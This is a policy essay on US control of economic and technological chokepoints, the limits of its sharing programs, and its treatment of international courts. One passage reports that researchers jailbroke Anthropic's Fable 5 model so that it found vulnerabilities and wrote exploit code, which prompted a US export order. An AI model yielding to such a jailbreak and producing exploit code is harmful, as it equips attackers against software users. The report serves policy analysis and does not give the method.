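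A state needs more than legal authority over the hub to use it against others. To monitor traffic, it needs an agency that can analyze the data, and either laws that let it demand the data from companies or spies who can take it. To cut users off, it needs a regulator that can order companies to refuse customers and punish companies that disobey. The United States has both abilities in finance, where the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces sanctions. The European Union has authority over SWIFT but can impose formal sanctions only when all its members agree.

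As of 2019, the United States could spy on foreign internet users but could not easily cut them off. The National Security Agency took huge amounts of foreigners' data from American technology companies, with or without the companies' knowledge, but the government had few legal means to make those companies refuse foreign customers. It had committed to leaving online business largely alone, and successive presidents thought an open internet helped both democracy and American companies. In 2016, after years of foreign complaints, it gave up its formal authority over the body that manages domain names. No equally powerful state forced it to, so this was a real case of self-limitation, although the spying continued.

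### Iran, with Europe and without it

In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its data to an international anti-money-laundering body. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury's access stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in 2006. European politicians protested, but EU governments came to accept it as long as the Americans shared what they learned.

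The United States first used SWIFT as a chokepoint in 2012. In February a Senate committee approved language that would have let the government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear program, ordered SWIFT to disconnect the banks. Iran's main banks, including its central bank, lost access to the international payment system. Iran's foreign minister made lifting sanctions a condition of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the SWIFT ban ended as part of it.

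This is good evidence for the defenders of American power. The United States and Europe acted together for a purpose that the UN Security Council had endorsed, and they relaxed the pressure once Iran had accepted limits without a war.

President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying with it. He restored sanctions that applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States. These "secondary sanctions" work because banks everywhere need access to American banks to make payments in dollars. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion in penalties for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

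France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet", and the EU forbade European companies to comply with the US sanctions, but most complied anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again. Britain, France and Germany set up their own payment channel, INSTEX, which completed one known transaction, for medical supplies, before they closed it in 2023.

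Farrell and Newman thought that the United States might have had trouble acting alone in 2012 if a united EU had opposed it. In 2018 it did act alone, and SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, complied. European authority over SWIFT provided much less protection than it seemed to. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that Iranian patients were suffering because banks feared American penalties and refused to handle payments for medicine, even though the sanctions exempted it.

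### From Huawei to rented chips

In technology, the United States has extended its authority to goods that foreigners make abroad. In 2019 the Commerce Department stopped American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei without a license, partly because it feared that Huawei's equipment would help China spy. Huawei could still buy advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. So in 2020 Commerce expanded its "foreign direct product rule", under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or tools. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software, so the rule covered TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

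In October 2022 the Commerce Department applied the same approach to a whole country, restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It argued that China would use them for weapons and surveillance. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, adopted similar controls in 2023 under American pressure.

Chinese companies then rented access to American AI chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips, as data centers there sold computing power to Chinese customers. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

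A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a license to send chips to any data center in the world that they know provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips can supply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad, so a data center owner in Jakarta may need US permission to take on a new Chinese customer.

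Exporters already needed licenses to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS cites the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company building a data center in São Paulo will therefore need a license that an American competitor may not need. The security concern may be sincere, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily, but the exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage abroad.

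The legal authority for the rule is contested. BIS had previously told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS has apparently claimed much of that authority without the new law. Commerce had already claimed similar authority over AI models.

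### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organizations, which used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

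Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

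Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic said he gave no details.

He cited two legal powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a license because its products might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China.

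But Commerce had never used them to control access to an AI model. A user abroad sends a question to a computer that Anthropic controls and gets an answer, while the model stays where it is. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, notes that BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that the industry took to mean such remote use was not an export. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict every foreigner.

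Legal scholars disagreed about how well the law supported the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought Commerce had a plausible case for controlling at least the model itself or dangerous outputs, but found a ban on all foreign use harder to justify. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

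On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos had so far returned only to a set of American organizations, and the company was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including all the foreign ones.

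Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models", as The Indian Express (2026) reported. Anthropic also made four commitments of its own:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security.
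- It would warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. These commitments give the US government more influence over future releases, but give no such influence to the other countries whose citizens and companies use the models.

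### A safety measure that shut out allies

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the order, which is that a government with evidence of a dangerous flaw should stop the export first and settle the technical questions afterward. A mistaken order would deprive users of a product for a few weeks, whereas waiting could let hackers damage banks or power grids if the danger was real. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused.

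The evidence for a serious danger is thin. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, Chinese spies could get everything the order denied them from models made in China. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but it also says that researchers at Commerce's AI testing center agreed that Fable's safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong.

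Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had already quarreled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. But OpenAI soon limited its next model to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat accepted that fear of China probably motivated the order, but he took it as a warning that Washington would hold the "on-off switch" if other economies came to run on American AI. He acknowledged that open models or European technology might prevent such dependence.

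Both readings can be true. Even if the officials acted in good faith, they cut off close allies on the same terms as China. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet British users lost access with no warning and no way to appeal. Similarly, Britain had helped build the atomic bomb before Congress ended its access to US nuclear information in 1946. Axios reported that losing the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, so an order intended to improve security left some friendly countries less secure for a time.

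The shutdown was short partly because it also hurt Americans. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it, and Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreign users, who would then lose the support of American customers with the same complaint. The staged return of Mythos already came close to this, since American organizations got it back first.

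### What limits the use of chokepoints

The main long-term limit on this power is other countries' ability to leave the network. Farrell and Newman warned that the more a state exploits its position, the more reason other states have to find alternatives. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese electronics company ZTE off from American parts, which nearly put it out of business. Trump soon reversed the decision in return for a large fine, but the Chinese government had already begun to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip.

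Alternatives take a long time to catch up, though. Anthropic estimates that Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and INSTEX failed even though three large European governments backed it. Farrell and Newman cite the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who predicts that American control of financial networks is most likely to end if allies defect, because they are the ones able to build substitutes. The threat of defection may discourage the worst abuses, but it would only weakly restrain a country with a commanding lead in AI, since any substitute would be much worse.

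Companies resist as well. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to China, and Commerce had to tighten the rules a year later. Physical goods can also be smuggled. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and therefore work badly for software. This is true of models that people can download, but Fable ran on computers Anthropic controlled, and one letter was enough to make it unavailable worldwide. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same evening.

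Washington also reverses its own measures. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July and then agreed to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share. These deals are hard to reconcile with the claim that such chips are too dangerous for China to have.

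Many of these concessions followed pressure from China. In late 2025 Beijing threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which American industry needs, and the two governments agreed to a truce that suspended some controls on each side. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had not added any organizations to its export blacklist since October 2025, its longest pause since 2008. China's leverage has won it some restraint, though the November rule on data centers shows that this leverage has limits. Because China obtained that restraint through its ability to retaliate, it is not evidence that the United States limits itself. Malaysia and Thailand, which have much less ability to retaliate, became subject to new licensing requirements in November because of what Chinese companies might do with chips on their territory.

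## When leading powers had something others needed, how much did they share?

The United States has also given other countries things it could have kept for itself. The Marshall Plan helped Western Europe recover from the Second World War, and Atoms for Peace spread civilian nuclear technology. The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) pays for HIV treatment, mostly in Africa. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave away vaccines after buying enough for its own people.

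| Program | What it shared | How soon | Cost to the United States | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Plan, 1948–51 | $13.3 billion, mostly as goods | Three years after the war, following earlier aid | About 1.1% of national output | Economic reforms and freer trade |
| Atoms for Peace, from 1953 | Reactors, fuel and training | Eight years after the first bombs | Little money, but a risk of spreading weapons | Peaceful use, usually with inspections |
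| PEPFAR, from 2003 | HIV drugs, tests and care | Seven years after effective treatment appeared | About 0.02% of output in 2026 | Rules on how to spend the money |
| COVID-19 vaccines, from 2021 | Nearly 700 million doses | Mostly after Americans had theirs | $4 billion for a global vaccine scheme, plus the doses | Officially nothing |

### Rebuilding Europe

The United States gave more than 90% of Marshall aid as grants, because loans would have left Europe deeper in debt. The aid paid for food, fuel and machinery, mostly from American suppliers. For each dollar of grants, the receiving government put an equal value of its own currency into a fund for projects such as power plants, and American officials had to approve the projects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018) adds that 5% of these funds could go toward running the program and buying raw materials that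 the United States needed.

Before accepting Europe's plan, the State Department insisted on production targets, stable currencies, lower trade barriers and a joint European organization. In April 1950, American officials withheld aid from Greece to force it to change its policies. But they also let the Europeans recommend how to divide the aid, and had little control over governments that used their local funds to pay off debt.

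Economic historians disagree about how much Marshall Plan aid achieved. Ritschl points out in *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* that it rarely exceeded 2.5% of the recipients' output. The United States had given more per year before the plan began. Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the aid made little direct difference to growth. Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen replied in 1993 that the aid's conditions mattered more than its size, because they pushed governments toward balanced budgets and free markets while the money made these reforms less painful.

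Ritschl puts more weight on how the United States used the aid to get Germany's neighbors to accept German recovery and postpone their claims for war debts and reparations. They might not have agreed on their own, and all of them gained from trading with a richer Germany. So some of the conditions the United States attached to the aid were good for the countries that had to meet them.

Fear of communism did the most to persuade Congress to fund the Marshall Plan. The Truman administration also promised new markets for American goods, but a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia shortly before the debate made the administration's case much stronger. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States shifted its aid toward rearming Europe.

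### Reactors for friends

The McMahon Act had denied American nuclear knowledge even to Britain. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in December 1953, when he offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world. Within four years, the United States had rewritten its laws to allow such sharing and helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage*.

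By the time the United States offered to share civilian nuclear technology under Atoms for Peace, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so American secrecy protected much less than it had in 1946. Sokolski (2024), in *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace*, sees the offer as a political response to a Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953. Fuhrmann, a political scientist, studied more than 2,000 nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and argued that suppliers used them to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies.

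Sharing also carried a serious risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually get them, even if the help was only training or a research reactor. Nicholas Miller (2017) disputed the broader link, finding that countries with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programs attract outside scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

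India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. It had promised to use both peacefully, but no inspectors checked. Congress responded in 1978 by setting much stricter terms for nuclear exports. The United States then stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power plant, although it had agreed in 1963 to supply it for thirty years. France took over as supplier in 1982.

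A country that leads in AI would have a similar reason to be careful about sharing, since a model that helps design medicines may also help design weapons. But it would also profit from keeping its best models to itself, and other countries would struggle to tell which was the main reason.

### PEPFAR and the closure of USAID

PEPFAR is the best evidence that the United States can be generous even when it has no rival to compete with for influence. President George W. Bush announced the program in January 2003, when no other country came close to American power. Congress has since provided over $130 billion, and the program reports that it has saved 26 million lives, according to KFF's *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026). On those figures, the funding comes to about $5,000 per life saved.

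Nobody can count these lives directly, so estimates of this kind use a model of the epidemic to work out how many people would have died without treatment. The results depend on what the modelers think other donors and governments would have done. Separate evidence also suggests that the benefit is large. In a 2012 study, Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared African countries with and without major PEPFAR programs, and estimated that PEPFAR had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths in nine countries by 2008. Kates, Crown and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV*, describe a similar association between PEPFAR and lower death rates from all causes between 2004 and 2018.

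But the help came late. Effective combinations of HIV drugs had been available in rich countries since 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. In the late 1990s, the US government pressed South Africa to give up a law that would have let it obtain cheaper medicines. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered the drugs for about $350 a year, and the United States launched PEPFAR only after treatment had become far cheaper.

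In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid. His administration canceled 83% of the programs of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had delivered much of PEPFAR's help, and closed the agency that July. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts could cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030. They based this on how death rates had varied with USAID funding across 133 countries and territories, and assumed that the cuts would last. The projection could be much too high if other donors and governments replace some of the money, or if countries that received more aid were improving for other reasons.

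Some data are now available to check projections of deaths from cuts to PEPFAR. Impact Counter's *PEPFAR Program Impact Tracker* used average rates to estimate about 176,000 deaths in the first year. The Center for Global Development thinks the true number is probably well below a similar projection of 200,000 a year. That projection assumed that Washington would not restore any funding or protect lifesaving services, and that nobody else would step in. The number of people on treatment has stayed roughly stable. The State Department also says that more than 3 million patients have moved to their own countries' programs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*.

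However, far fewer people were tested, started treatment or received preventive drugs, so some of the harm may not appear for years. Researchers at the AIDS foundation amfAR described "not a collapse but a narrowing" of services, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

The administration is replacing the old system by signing health agreements with individual governments. The United States planned to keep paying in full for medicines and frontline health workers in 2026, then pay less each year while the other governments paid more. It also plans to provide long-acting preventive injections to as many as 3 million people by 2028. In some of the agreements, the United States asks for health data in return. Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of that country's agreement in December 2025.

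Congress still gave PEPFAR $6 billion for 2026, so American generosity has not ended. But a new president disrupted the program in a few weeks, even though both parties had supported it for two decades, and the patients who depended on it had no say.

### Vaccines at home first

The US government ordered COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. By February 2021, it had ordered 600 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna, enough for 300 million people. Such orders encouraged companies to build factories early, which eventually helped other countries too. But they also put Americans among the first to get doses, along with people in other rich countries that had ordered early.

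Poorer countries relied heavily on COVAX, an international scheme for buying and distributing vaccines. The Trump administration refused to join, but President Biden brought the US in on his second day in office. COVAX said it would deliver at least 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to WHO's *COVAX Announces new agreement, plans for first deliveries* (2021). By April 2021, 87% of the doses used worldwide had gone to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and only 0.2% to low-income ones, according to Health Policy Watch's *Battling 'supply constraints', COVAX May Only Deliver 20% Of Vaccine Target*.

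That September, COVAX cut its forecast for the year to 1.425 billion doses. Only 20% of people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries had received a first dose, compared with 80% in richer ones, according to a statement published by ReliefWeb. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022.

COVAX did much better in the end. Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that helped run it, says the scheme delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the end of 2023. Two-dose coverage in the lower-income countries it served reached 57%, compared with 67% worldwide. Researchers at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that COVAX vaccines had prevented 2.7 million deaths in those countries by the end of 2022.

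The United States donated more COVID-19 vaccine doses than any other country, and Biden said it wanted no favors in return. But its large donations began only once most Americans who wanted a vaccine could get one. In early 2021, it held tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator had not authorized, and it lent only about 4 million to Canada and Mexico that March. RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that COVAX had too few doses before 2022 and then a surplus, partly because it accepted so many donations.

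India behaved similarly. It sent about 66 million doses to more than 90 countries in early 2021, when it had few cases. When infections surged, the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main supplier, stopped exporting so it could supply Indians. India was much poorer than the United States and faced a worse emergency, but both governments gave freely only when their own people seemed safe.

Poorer countries also wanted to make vaccines themselves. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Drug companies replied that patents were not the main obstacle, since new manufacturers would also need ingredients, equipment and know-how. The United States at first opposed the waiver but backed one for vaccines in May 2021, while the European Union, Britain and Switzerland kept resisting. The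 organization's members agreed on a much narrower version in June 2022, when there was already a glut of vaccines.

### What generosity depended on

Competition with the Soviet Union helps explain both the Marshall Plan and Atoms for Peace. PEPFAR shows that such programs don't require a rival, but it took a far smaller share of American output than the Marshall Plan. Four programs are too few to prove that rivalry explains the difference in size, but a hegemon without a rival would still have less reason to make expensive gifts.

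The United States was more willing to share things once they had become cheap, such as HIV drugs after 2001 and spare vaccines after mid-2021. This gives defenders of American leadership their best reason for optimism. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the share of output that now funds PEPFAR would be worth $60 billion a year. The United States could then do enormous good at a tiny cost relative to its economy, although the relative cost of HIV treatment was already tiny in 2025.

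Even without a rival, a leading power would have a commercial reason to share. Marshall aid helped American exporters as well as Europeans, because Europe needed American goods but lacked the dollars to buy them. A dominant AI supplier might likewise subsidize access to attract customers. But it could later raise the price, and it would have little commercial reason to serve people who could never pay. The American AI export program promotes sales of American chips and models abroad rather than giving them away.

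Domestic need may be the biggest obstacle to sharing AI. A person needs only a few doses of a vaccine, so a rich country eventually has enough. Demand for computing power has no such limit, because Americans could always use more of it for research, business or defense. A government that promised to share what was left after meeting its own needs might never have to share anything beyond published discoveries.

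### Promises to share AI's gains

Some proposals would set the terms of sharing before the gains arrive. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract under which an AI company would give away part of any profits that were very large relative to world output. In their example, the company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion would owe $209 billion.

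A court could enforce such a contract, but no frontier lab has publicly signed one. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, before there were any excess profits to share, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares and ended that promise. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, which could still make it extremely rich.

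Other proposals involve governments, but none obliges the United States to share anything. In 2025, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues distinguished between sharing resources for building AI (such as computing power), access to finished models, and money. Money would be harder to take back than access to a model. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which borrows from Atoms for Peace, the United States and its allies would regulate their own AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries develop AI skills and computing power, but it would depend on voluntary contributions.

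The rules for sharing pandemic influenza vaccines are more binding. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus because it expected foreign companies to use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) reached a compromise in 2011. Manufacturers that want virus samples from the WHO's network sign contracts promising the WHO a share of the vaccines or other supplies they make in a future flu pandemic.

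Indonesia had leverage because it held something the companies needed. Countries that supply minerals, chipmaking machines or sites for data centers could likewise demand guaranteed computing power. But no flu pandemic has yet tested the contracts, and they bind the companies rather than the governments that could block their exports.

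## Do international rules and past promises bind the United States?

A court can make a company keep a contract to share vaccines or AI profits. Governments make promises to one another mostly through treaties and less formal agreements, which are hard to enforce against a powerful government. If the United States promised to share advanced AI or not to use it in certain ways, other countries would have to judge that promise largely by how the United States has treated earlier rules and agreements.

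### Rules for other countries

Ruggie points out in *American Exceptionalism, Exemptionalism, and Global Governance* that the United States did more than any other country to create the international system that followed the Second World War. The United States has also tried to exempt itself from many of the international rules it promoted for others, a habit Ignatieff calls exemptionalism in *American Exceptionalism and Human Rights*.

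He distinguishes exemptionalism from double standards, judging oneself and one's friends more leniently than one's enemies. The United States has, for example, condemned abuses in Iran and North Korea while excusing them in Egypt and Uzbekistan. He also describes legal isolationism, the reluctance of American judges to take guidance from foreign or international law. Washington would be practicing exemptionalism if it demanded inspections of Chinese AI labs but refused them for American ones, and applying a double standard if it accepted inspections but ignored violations by its allies. The legal scholar Harold Koh, in *On American Exceptionalism*, considers double standards the most destructive form of exceptionalism.

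One explanation Ignatieff discusses is power. Middle-sized countries such as Canada and Germany give up some freedom under international law but gain protection from stronger countries. The United States needs that protection less, and no other country can punish it for staying out. If this explanation is right, a commanding lead in AI would make the United States even less willing to accept international rules.

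### Nicaragua goes to court

In the early 1980s, the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and helped mine Nicaragua's harbors. In April 1984, Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between countries.

The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 and had promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the Reagan administration announced that the acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect. The court held the United States to its promise and agreed to hear the case. The United States then withdrew from the proceedings, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it would no longer accept the court's general jurisdiction.

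In June 1986, the International Court of Justice voted twelve to three to reject the United States' argument that it had acted in collective self-defense. The court also found that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation. The UN Charter requires countries to obey the court's judgments in cases to which they are parties, but enforcement is up to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

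The United States used its veto in July and again on October 28, 1986, when eleven of the council's fifteen members voted for a resolution that, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*, called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment. Ten days earlier, President Reagan had signed a law authorizing more help for the Contras. According to the United Nations record of the debate, the American delegate argued that the United States had never consented to the court's jurisdiction over the case. But the court's founding statute, which the United States had accepted, lets it settle disputes about its own jurisdiction.

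Nicaragua never received the compensation, and a new government friendlier to the United States dropped the case in 1991. American military aid to the Contras had ended in 1988 because the House of Representatives voted against providing more. The judgment had little visible effect on American conduct.

Other great powers have behaved similarly. China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and Russia ignored the ICJ's 2022 order to stop its invasion of Ukraine. The United States may be no worse than its rivals in this respect, but that does not make it self-limiting.

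### The campaign against the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is a separate court that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, generally lets it try citizens of member countries and anyone accused of committing these crimes on a member's territory. It can therefore try American soldiers for crimes in a member country, even though the United States is not a member. French courts can already try an American for a murder committed in France, but the US government objects to member countries giving that power to an international court it never agreed to join.

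President Clinton signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, in December 2000, but he recommended against ratifying it until the court met American concerns. President George W. Bush renounced the signature in May 2002. That August he signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act, which barred most cooperation with the court and cut military aid to many of its members. The act also authorized the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the court, and critics called it the Hague Invasion Act.

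A country could keep its aid by signing a bilateral immunity agreement, in which it promised not to hand Americans over to the court. About a hundred countries signed. Others, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, refused and lost aid. American commanders complained that the cuts were damaging their relations with Latin American armies, and by 2008 Congress had repealed the restrictions on military aid.

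Meanwhile, the United States found the International Criminal Court useful for pursuing people from other countries. In 2005 it allowed the Security Council to refer the killings in Sudan's Darfur region to the court, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya. Both resolutions exempted foreign personnel from countries that had not joined the court, such as the United States. In 2023 the Biden administration shared evidence of Russian war crimes in Ukraine with the court, according to JNS's *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026).

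President Trump has gone much further than seeking an exemption. He first sanctioned court officials in 2020 over an investigation that included American conduct in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. Trump signed a new sanctions order in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By August 2026 he had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

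In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the International Criminal Court. Zoryan Institute's *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* reports that the State Department's list of possible measures included pressure on countries that depend on American military protection. On October 9, the United States sanctioned the whole court, so Americans and American companies now need a license to supply it with money, goods or services. The broadest of the temporary licenses expires on April 7, 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*.

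The sanctions work through the same chokepoints as those on Iran, and they had practical effects well before that deadline:

- Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.
- The court ended its relationship with the French insurer Axa, which does business in the United States, and had to look for European replacements for American software, according to The Week's *America's war on the ICC*.
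- Member countries moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague.
- A partner organization pulled out of a project to provide medical services to victims, which delayed it by more than a year, according to AP's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*.
- Seven countries announced within a year that they would leave the court, and Chad cited the United States as a reason.

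Canada, Britain, Japan and five other allied governments jointly objected to the October sanctions, but some members of the International Criminal Court also want to negotiate. The United States wants the court to have power only over citizens of member countries, according to Arab News' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. Diplomats at the court's meeting expected members to refuse blanket immunity, but one mentioned a possible exemption for soldiers on international missions. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) argues that meeting the American demands would effectively let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute.

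The American objections have some force. The United States never promised to obey the court, and Americans have no vote in choosing its judges. The court is slow, with 15 convictions in about 20 years, and has mostly pursued people from weaker countries. But Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC Hours After Former Judge Wins Nobel* (2026) notes that the court has already closed its investigation of American soldiers in Afghanistan. The United States is sanctioning judges from friendly democracies for applying a treaty that their own countries ratified.

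Dismantling the court would also free other leaders from it, including President Vladimir Putin, for whom it has issued an arrest warrant over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The campaign has therefore gone beyond exemptionalism, in which a country exempts itself from rules but leaves them in place for everyone else.

Many countries would like an international body to inspect AI labs or verify limits on AI. Such a body would need bank accounts, software and a lot of computing power, and American companies are the leading suppliers of much of this. If the body reached a conclusion that the US government disliked, the United States could use sanctions against it, as it is doing against the ICC.

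### Keeping rules without joining

Defenders of the United States reply that it takes treaties seriously enough to refuse those it might not keep. Some governments ratify human rights treaties and then imprison their critics. Ignatieff thinks the United States complies with its treaties no worse than other democracies do, and notes that failing to ratify a treaty is different from violating it. For example, the United States has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Somalia was the only other country that had not ratified it when he wrote, but that does not mean the United States protects children as poorly as Somalia does.

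The law of the sea is a good test of this reply. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN convention because he objected to its rules for mining the deep seabed. But in March 1983 he announced that the United States would follow the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the sea. It has largely done so since, and it respects the coastal zones that the convention gives to other countries.

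In 1994, other countries agreed to change the mining rules to meet most American objections, and Clinton sent the revised convention to the Senate. The full Senate never voted on it, although presidents of both parties, the Navy and many American companies supported it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, enough to block the two-thirds majority it needed.

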